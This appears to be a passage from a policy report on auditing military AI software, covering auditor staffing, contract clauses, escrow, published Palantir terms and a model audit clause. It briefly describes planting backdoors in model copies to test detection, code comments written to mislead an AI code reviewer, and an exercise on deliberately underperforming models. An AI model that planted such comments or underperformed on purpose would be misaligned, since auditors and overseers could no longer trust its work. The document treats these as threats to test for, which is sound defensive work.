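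Each country would have to trust the other with knowledge of its weaknesses. If the joint team found a way into the launcher software, one government might want to keep the flaw secret so that its intelligence service could exploit it elsewhere. A French auditor examining a French product for Germany would also face a conflict of interest. The allies could agree to report every finding to both ministries at the same time, and each could keep a few people who can repeat the joint team's tests. If the supplier is American, the ITAR approvals have to cover both nationalities.

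University researchers can answer rare, difficult questions, such as whether a new method of finding backdoors works on the detector's type of model. A ministry may need that knowledge for only three weeks a year, too little to occupy a full-time expert. The British guidance *Defence research security* requires the ministry to be confident that a university can protect the people, information and data involved. The ministry should also ask whether the supplier or one of its competitors funds the laboratory. Where possible, the ministry can give the academics a similar model trained on public images, in which domestic staff have planted a backdoor. The academics can then develop and publish a method without a clearance, and cleared staff can apply it to the real detector.

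Reservists bring civilian skills, and the ministry doesn't have to match their civilian salaries all year. The British armed forces already recruit digital specialists into the reserves, and the AI company Faculty suggested to the Defence Committee that reservists could label moderately sensitive training data. But if each serves four weeks a year, it would take 72 reservists to supply the 288 person-weeks in the illustration. Some may work for the supplier in civilian life, so the ministry has to check their employers as well as their backgrounds. The vetting guidance lets departments give reservists shorter clearances because their managers see less of them day to day.

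A national AI institute could employ experts whom no single ministry can afford, and lend them to the armed forces, the police and the intelligence services. Britain's AI Security Institute already has relevant experience from helping to run the exercise on deliberately underperforming models. Karner and colleagues think that public laboratories could do most of the testing while each organisation adds tests for its own needs, but they warn of queues if demand exceeds capacity. Specialists in commercial models might also miss faults that appear only when a model runs inside a military system. The ministry would have to trust the institute with its test footage, and trust it to publish or report a harsh finding about a company whose cooperation the institute needs for other research.

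AI tools can help with the most tedious part of the work, reading the code. They can go through millions of lines in hours or days, where a single inspector would need decades, and compare each release with the last. People still have to investigate what the tools flag and decide whether an odd-looking function is dangerous. As with backdoor searches, auditors can plant known flaws in a copy of the code to measure how many the tools miss.

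A ministry that uses an AI tool to review source code has to trust another supplier, often from the same country as the first. A hosted tool would send the code to an outside company, which the platform's supplier would probably forbid and American export rules might prohibit. The ministry could avoid this by running a model on its own isolated machines, even if a hosted one is more capable. The platform's developers could also leave comments in the code written to mislead an AI reviewer. Domestic staff can test for this by removing the comments, running the tool again and examining any function whose result changes.

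## Writing audit access into contracts

Trained and cleared staff still need a legal right to examine the product. The British defence ministry ran into problems because it lacked this right when it bought eight Chinook Mk3 helicopters from Boeing. In July 1995 it had decided that eight of the 14 Chinooks it was buying should have longer range, night-vision sensors and better navigation, for use by special forces. The eight were expected to cost £259 million, and the first six were originally due in November 1998 (National Audit Office, 2004).

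The new displays did not fit the existing cockpit. The ministry could not afford the fully digital cockpit of the Dutch Chinooks within the programme's budget, so it combined parts of the old cockpit with new digital displays. Officials expected to show that the software was safe by comparing it with the Dutch version. The contract therefore did not require anyone to analyse the code and documentation against British defence standards. But the mixed cockpit was unique, and the comparison failed.

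By December 2001 the ministry had accepted all eight helicopters, and Boeing had done everything the contract required. Because nobody could show that the flight displays met British standards, pilots had to stay above 500 feet, keep clear of cloud and fly by what they could see outside. The helicopters were useful only for limited trials.

One of the main avionics contractors later offered access to some software data. The National Audit Office warned that the analysis would be slow and expensive and might still fail, because the old software did not suit the usual methods of checking. So a ministry should ask for the code before it signs, and find out whether its staff could analyse it.

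When the National Audit Office reported on the helicopters again in June 2008, they had been in storage since 2001. The ministry had spent years on a plan to make them fit for special forces, but in March 2007 it chose to convert them to a simpler standard instead because it urgently needed helicopters in Afghanistan. The Ministry of Defence says it signed a $115 million contract with Boeing for the conversion in December 2007. FlightGlobal reports that the abandoned plan would have cost £85 million more. The total cost, from the original purchase to the end of the conversion, was about £422 million, £163 million more than the ministry had first expected.

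The missing software access caused only part of the extra cost. In its *Report on MoD's Chinook helicopter programme* (2009), the Public Accounts Committee also blamed slow decisions, and noted that the estimate for the conversion grew by 70 per cent after the ministry failed to consult Boeing. But the committee's chairman, Edward Leigh, said buying the aircraft without securing access to the source code had "hamstrung" the programme from the start.

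In HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes on the Fourth to the Sixth*, the ministry promised not to place contracts until it had arranged access to essential source code or found another suitable way to assure safety. It would also count a refusal of access against a bidder. This leaves room for argument about which code is essential. Officials might also decide that software which recommends targets doesn't raise the kind of safety question that grounds a helicopter.

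### What an audit clause has to settle

If the contract for the launcher detector lets the ministry "audit the supplier's records once a year on reasonable notice", the supplier could comply by showing an accountant its invoices. The clause would not entitle the ministry's staff to the model weights.

A useful clause lists what auditors may see. For the detector, this includes the complete source code with its build tools, the weights of every version the ministry has used, the supplier's test results and the logs of its engineers' work. The clause should mention failed tests explicitly. The buyer also needs permission to scan the software, attack a copy of it and plant harmless backdoors in copies of the model, because standard software licences often forbid such tests.

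The supplier cannot grant access it doesn't have, so if its platform sends queries to another company's language model, it must obtain the same audit rights from that company. It must do so before signing its contract with the ministry, because the other company has little reason to agree afterwards.

Suppliers often want to approve the auditor. They can fairly object to someone who also works for a competitor, but a general veto would let them reject anyone who had been thorough elsewhere. The contract could give the supplier five days to object on listed grounds. It should also extend access to outside auditors the ministry appoints, such as a domestic testing firm or an ally's specialists, since the ministry may not have enough auditors of its own.

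The place of inspection matters because it can determine which tools auditors have. A supplier might let them read the source code only on a company laptop in a company office, without tools to search it or build the program. After a month there, they could still not know whether the code matches the installed software. If the supplier insists on using its own building, the ministry should at least bring its own isolated computer.

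Annual audits are too infrequent for software with twelve releases a year. The buyer can instead negotiate the right to an audit after certain events, such as the retraining of a model or a serious mistake in operation. Four weeks' notice is reasonable for a planned inspection because the supplier has to make engineers available. After a suspected break-in, four weeks would give someone time to delete the logs, so the contract should require the supplier to preserve its records immediately and admit auditors within a couple of days. Domestic staff shouldn't have to give notice before examining files on the ministry's own machines.

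If the supplier charges a daily rate for answering questions, an official with a tight budget may not ask many. It is better to include a fixed number of engineers' days in the price. The supplier can pay for a repeat audit if the first one finds a serious fault.

Confidentiality terms determine who hears about a fault. Auditors have to protect the supplier's trade secrets, but a clause that makes everything about the product confidential could stop the minister from telling parliament that a detector failed in fog. The contract should therefore let the ministry share findings with ministers, allies that use the same product and, in private, a parliamentary committee. It should also let the ministry publish whether the system passed.

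The contract also needs to say what happens after a bad result. Huawei's British inspectors reported the same build problems two years apart because their reports did not oblige the company to fix anything. A contract can let the ministry set a deadline for repairs, withhold payment until its own staff confirm them, and end the deal if the supplier misses the deadline. This works best if both sides have agreed on a required score. If the contract promises that the system will find 90 out of 100 launchers in each listed condition, and the staff's tests show that it finds 60 in fog, the supplier has little room to dispute the failure.

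### Source-code escrow

In escrow, the supplier deposits its source code with a neutral third party. That party releases the code to the buyer if a listed event occurs, usually the supplier's bankruptcy or its failure to maintain the product. Suppliers accept escrow more readily than inspection because the buyer will probably never see the code.

For the same reason, escrow does little for verification. Neither a suspected backdoor nor a failed accuracy test is normally a release event, so a ministry could pay for escrow for ten years without any of its staff reading the code.

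The deposit may also fail to produce a working system when the ministry needs one. The supplier might have deposited version 3 and nothing later, while the armed forces run version 4.2. The deposit might lack the compiler, the outside components or the keys needed to sign updates so that the machines will accept them. The inspectors in Banbury took years to rebuild Huawei's products even though they could ask the supplier for help, and a ministry that receives an unfamiliar archive from a bankrupt company would not have that help.

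For an AI system, the deposit also needs to include the model's weights, training data and training procedure. The detector would not work without the weights. If the buyer had the weights but not the training data and procedure, it could run the detector and perhaps adjust it, but could not retrain it from scratch when the enemy changes its vehicles. If the platform relies on another company's hosted model, the deposit will not include that model.

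The ministry can find most of these gaps by rehearsing a release. Once a year, domestic staff open a copy of the deposit on an isolated machine, build the program, load the weights, run the usual 500 clips and compare the result with the version in service. The contract has to permit this, because an ordinary escrow agreement keeps the buyer out until a release event. Such access makes escrow a form of source-code inspection, so a supplier that offered escrow to avoid inspection will probably resist the term.

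### The Palantir terms released in Australia

Defence ministries seldom publish their software contracts, but the Australian government released papers from its dealings with Palantir in May 2026 under its freedom-of-information law. The Australian Department of Defence's *Palantir Terms of Service* (2026) contains two versions of the company's terms and a purchase order dated 6 February 2026. The order is for A$7.64 million including tax, over two financial years, and describes the product only as "Palantir Platform".

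Clause 2.6 entitles the customer to three documents on written request, no more than once per calendar year:

- a SOC 2 Type II report, in which outside accountants assess whether a company's security controls worked over a period of time
- a penetration test attestation letter, which confirms that testers have tried to break into the company's systems
- an ISO 27001 certificate, which confirms that the company manages information security in line with an international standard.

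Documents of this kind rely on outside assessors, so they are better evidence than a salesman's assurance. But the supplier normally hires the assessors and agrees with them on what they will examine, and an attestation letter usually omits the individual flaws the testers found. All three documents concern the company's own security practices, but here the form lists the customer as the host and Australia as the region, so the machines that need protecting belong to the Australian department. None of the documents covers the software's accuracy.

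The terms mostly rule out inspection by the buyer, which would address different questions. The customer receives the software in object code, the machine-readable form. The customer may not decompile, scan or reverse-engineer Palantir's technology, or try to discover its source code or underlying algorithms, unless the law overrides the ban. Penetration tests also need Palantir's authorisation. One version of the terms also gives the customer "no right to audit or inspect Palantir" unless the law requires it. The other version omits that sentence, and the purchase order does not indicate which version applies.

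These terms don't stop Australian staff from running the software on their own data and counting the errors, as long as they aren't doing so to design a similar product. That is a black-box test, and staff would need extra permission to inspect the software's internal workings. An order form could grant this permission, because both versions of the standard terms give the order form priority if the two conflict.

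The terms also limit the customer's remedies if an audit finds a fault. Palantir promises that the service will largely match its documentation, but does not guarantee any results. If the service falls short of that promise and Palantir fails to fix it within 30 days, the customer can end the agreement and get back part of its fees. An auditor who found that the software gave bad recommendations would first have to show that they fell short of what the documentation describes.

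The visible redactions in the purchase order cover officials' contact details, under an exemption for information that could harm an agency's operations. The vague product description obscures more than these redactions do. The order shows what the department paid and which certificates it may request, but not which decisions the software supports.

### Which official rules help an auditor

Standard conditions in British defence contracts give the buyer access to the supplier's records. The Ministry of Defence's *Palantir Technologies UK Ltd / UK MoD Enterprise Agreement (EA) 2022-2025* requires Palantir and its subcontractors to keep all records connected with the contract for at least six years after it ends. They must let the ministry see and copy these records on reasonable notice. The National Audit Office can also see relevant records for its financial audits and value-for-money studies.

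| Point | Terms released in Australia | British agreement of 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| What the buyer may see | Three security documents, once a calendar year | Records connected with the contract, on reasonable notice |
| Sharing with outside experts | Representatives who need the information and have agreed to keep it secret | Advisers with a confidentiality agreement; the ministry tries to give Palantir three business days' notice |
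| Telling parliament | No specific permission | Specific permission to inform parliament and its committees |
| If the two sides' terms conflict | Terms attached to the buyer's purchase order do not bind Palantir | The ministry's conditions outrank the schedules, which include Palantir's terms of use |

The last row may be the most valuable for an auditor. If Palantir's terms of use contained an audit ban like the one in the Australian papers, the British ministry's right to see records would still prevail. But "records" probably does not include source code or model weights. The word suits delivery notes and progress reports much better, and a supplier's lawyers would surely argue this. Another standard British condition lets officials visit a contractor's premises to monitor progress and quality, but does not give them a right to rebuild the software.

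Britain's policy on dependable AI in defence, JSP 936, dates from November 2024. It sets out how ministry staff should manage the risks of AI throughout a system's life and makes named senior officers responsible. Because it is an internal directive, it binds a supplier only if the contract repeats its requirements. An official could therefore have a duty to assess a model but no right to the information needed to do so.

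Under American defence rules, the government's rights to software depend mainly on who paid to develop it. If the government paid for everything, it gets unlimited rights to use the software. If it shared the cost with the supplier, it can normally use the software for government purposes, and if the supplier paid, the government's rights are much narrower. For commercial products, the defence department generally accepts the licence that the supplier offers to other customers. In all these cases, the contract must separately order delivery of the source code, because the government may have full rights to use the code without having a copy.

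Newer American rules deal specifically with AI. In April 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to seek contract terms on testing, monitoring and the use of government data, and to avoid dependence on one vendor. Its guidance does not cover national security systems, which would include most targeting software. A July 2025 executive order on political bias in language models tells officials to avoid, where practicable, demanding model weights. The order allows exceptions for national security systems, but it does little to encourage buyers to ask for the access needed to search for backdoors.

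The Dutch defence ministry attaches security requirements, long known as ABDO, to contracts that involve classified information. The requirements cover areas including staff screening, buildings and computer networks, and the military intelligence service checks whether companies comply. These checks are meant to protect Dutch secrets, not to test the product.

The European Union's model clauses for buying AI come closest to what an auditor needs. The version for high-risk systems, updated in March 2025, requires suppliers to provide documentation and cooperate with audits. The clauses are voluntary, and the EU's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes. A defence ministry can still copy the wording, and it can ask a supplier that has accepted these terms from a city council to justify refusing them for an army.

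| Rules | What they offer an auditor | Do they reach military purchases? |
|---|---|---|
| British standard defence conditions | Contract records and visits to premises | Yes, if the contract includes them |
| JSP 936 | Duties for the ministry's own staff | Yes, but they do not bind suppliers directly |
| American software-rights rules | Rights to use software; source code only if the contract orders it | Yes, for American purchases |
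| American guidance on buying AI | Terms on testing, monitoring and data | Not for national security systems |
| Dutch security requirements | Checks on how a company protects secrets | Yes, for classified contracts |
| EU model AI clauses | Documentation and audits | Only if the ministry chooses to use them |

### Bargaining with an established supplier

A ministry can ask for all of this most easily before it depends on the product. Britain's first three-year enterprise agreement with Palantir began in December 2022 and was worth £75.2 million, according to the Ministry of Defence (2023). The ministry awarded the next one without competition. It runs from April 2026 to March 2029 and is worth £240.6 million, more than three times as much.

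The Ministry of Defence's *UK5* (2025), the notice that announced the second award, justifies the award by stating that only Palantir could license the system and only Palantir had the "design familiarity and technical expertise" to support it fully. A new supplier would have to rebuild the system, get it accredited again and retrain the users. UK Defence Journal's *MoD confirms Palantir contract was direct award* reports that Pollard gave parliament the same two legal grounds, a lack of alternatives and the need for compatibility.

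These may be good reasons not to change supplier during military operations. They also suggest that the ministry would find it hard to verify the system alone, since it believes nobody outside the company knows the design well enough to support the system. A supplier that reads such a notice also learns that the customer can't easily leave.

David Allen Green, a former government procurement lawyer, argues in *Land and Expand* that the ministry should have foreseen this in 2022. The first agreement listed an exit management plan among its schedules, but the government did not publish them. Green infers that any plan was too weak to make a competition possible three years later. That seems plausible, although the ministry might have had a workable plan and preferred to stay with Palantir. A defence minister told parliament that the 2022 agreement had enabled Palantir to "embed itself in all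 sorts of operations" (Hansard).

The ministry still had some bargaining power. Ministers said they had secured new commitments from Palantir, including £1.5 billion of investment in Britain, a mentoring scheme for small defence companies and a European defence headquarters in London. A company willing to promise that much might also have agreed to let British staff inspect its code. The contract may contain such a right that ministers did not mention.

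Outsiders can't check the contract's full terms. The Ministry of Defence's *MOD Palantir Enterprise Agreement* (2026), the official notice of the signed contract, lists what the ministry will measure every three months: whether the platform is available, how quickly Palantir responds to problems, whether it meets the requirements of individual programmes, and its social commitments. The programme requirements might include accuracy, but the notice doesn't mention it. The notice offered a redacted copy of the contract on request, but as Amin points out, the Procurement Act requires a department to publish such a contract within 90 days or state why it is withholding it. An official blamed an "admin error" and the ministry promised to publish a redacted copy "imminently", but it had not appeared by 12 November 2026.

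Australia's position looks similar on a smaller scale. The Australian Department of Defence (2026) raised the value of its Palantir contract to A$10.39 million in April, and had invited only one supplier to ensure compatibility with what it already used. The Australian Department of Defence (2026) also released an email in which an official hoped the government's standard rules on supplier conduct would not "cause any issues for Palantir" and asked the company to report any concerns. The email was polite and the matter was minor, but an official who is this cautious about general conduct rules may find it difficult to demand Palantir's source code.

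A ministry that already depends on a supplier gets another chance to negotiate audit rights whenever it renews or expands the contract. It can offer a longer term in exchange, or negotiate together with allies that use the same product. According to Amin and Geoghegan, the review that Palantir led for the British ministry recommended letting the ministry expand proven contracts without new competitions. That would save time, but the ministry would lose some of its chances to negotiate access unless it made inspection a condition of each expansion.

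### When the vendor wants to check the customer

In the American dispute over military use of language models, the supplier, Anthropic, wanted assurances about what its customer, the US defence department, would do. The department gave Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each in July 2025. Anthropic's terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use".

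Anthropic refused to drop its two restrictions. On 27 February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth said the department would treat Anthropic as a supply chain risk. Anthropic challenged the decision in court. OpenAI announced its own agreement, also on 27 February. The agreement allowed all lawful uses but included wording on surveillance and autonomous weapons that referred to existing laws and policies. OpenAI said it would provide the models only through the cloud, keep control of its safety filters and involve employees with security clearances.

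A vendor cannot tell whether a customer is following a restriction if the customer runs the model on isolated machines. OpenAI's arrangement addresses this by keeping the model where the company can see some of how the department uses it. If a foreign ministry accepted the same arrangement, vendor staff could learn about its operations, and its own staff could not examine the weights to check what the vendor had supplied.

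The department objected that elected governments, not companies, should decide how armed forces use lawful tools. Anthropic was concerned that a promise of lawful use means little if the law permits something dangerous or nobody outside the department can see what happens. Both sides have a point, and a contract can partly satisfy them. An inspector who works for the state but not for the unit using the model could examine the logs and tell the vendor only whether the unit had kept to the agreed restrictions. The vendor would have to trust the inspector, much as the ministry has to trust certificates from a vendor.

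An audit of the software should also cover usage restrictions. A supplier may enforce them with filters that refuse certain requests, and a filter designed to block illegal surveillance could also block a legitimate search for a missing patrol. The contract should require the supplier to disclose every filter and let domestic staff test it before the armed forces rely on the model.

### Suppliers' objections

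Suppliers have good reasons to protect their source code and weights, which may be the most valuable things they own. The Australian terms forbid customers from studying Palantir's technology to build something similar. The Dutch ministry is planning a replacement for Palantir's software, so the company could reasonably worry that an auditor who read its code would be advising a European competitor a few months later. The ministry can respond by barring auditors from the replacement project for two years and by letting the supplier monitor the room where they read the code, but not what they search for.

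Inspection also creates security risks. A complete copy of the code or an auditor's list of unrepaired faults would help anyone planning an attack. To reduce these risks, the inspectors can work on isolated machines, take no copies home and keep the list as secret as the system itself. A supplier may say that its own government forbids it to share the material with foreigners. It can check by applying for the necessary export approvals before signing, and the ministry can make the purchase conditional on getting them.

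A ministry that employed eight auditors at £150,000 a year each, including overheads, would spend £1.2 million a year, or about 1.5 per cent of the average annual value of Britain's current agreement with Palantir. The supplier would have costs too, mainly its engineers' time, and these would multiply if thirty customers each wanted an audit. Customers that use the same version could share one inspection of the code. For a small company with a £200,000 product, even one full inspection might cost more than the contract is worth. In that case, the ministry could settle for black-box tests, provided it uses the product only where mistakes do little harm.

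If a supplier still refuses audit access, the ministry can keep its 2009 promise and count the refusal against the bid. If it buys the product anyway because nothing else is good enough, the minister should tell parliament what the staff could not inspect.

### A model clause

The following wording is for a ministry that runs the software on its own machines. Lawyers would have to adapt the wording to national law, and the numbers are starting points for negotiation.

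1. The buyer may audit the system, including every AI model and outside component in it. The buyer may use its own staff or appoint others who hold the necessary clearance and do not work for the supplier's competitors.
2. With each release, the supplier shall deliver the installed files, the model weights and all its test results, including failures. It shall open the complete source code, build tools, training records and maintenance logs to inspection.
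3. The buyer may test, scan and attack copies of the system, and may alter copies of its models for testing. No other term of this contract limits these rights.
4. Auditors shall inspect source code on isolated machines that the buyer controls, at a site that both parties accept. They may use their own tools and rebuild the program.
5. The buyer may audit every major release on 20 working days' notice. If it suspects a security breach or a serious error, it need give only two working days' notice, and the supplier shall preserve all relevant records at once.
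6. Each party pays its own costs. The price includes 30 days of the supplier's engineers' time a year. The supplier pays for a repeat audit if the first finds a serious fault.
7. Before the buyer accepts the system, the supplier shall obtain matching rights from its subcontractors and all export approvals that an audit requires.
8. Auditors shall protect the supplier's trade secrets and shall not work on a competing product for two years. The buyer may report findings to ministers, parliamentary committees and allied governments that use the system, and may publish whether it passed.
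9. A serious fault is a missed accuracy target, an undisclosed function, or a difference between the inspected code and the installed program that the supplier cannot explain. The supplier shall repair it within 30 days. Until the buyer's staff confirm the repair, the buyer may stop using the system and withhold payment. If they cannot confirm it within 90 days of the finding, the buyer may end the contract and recover the fees it has paid for the unused period.
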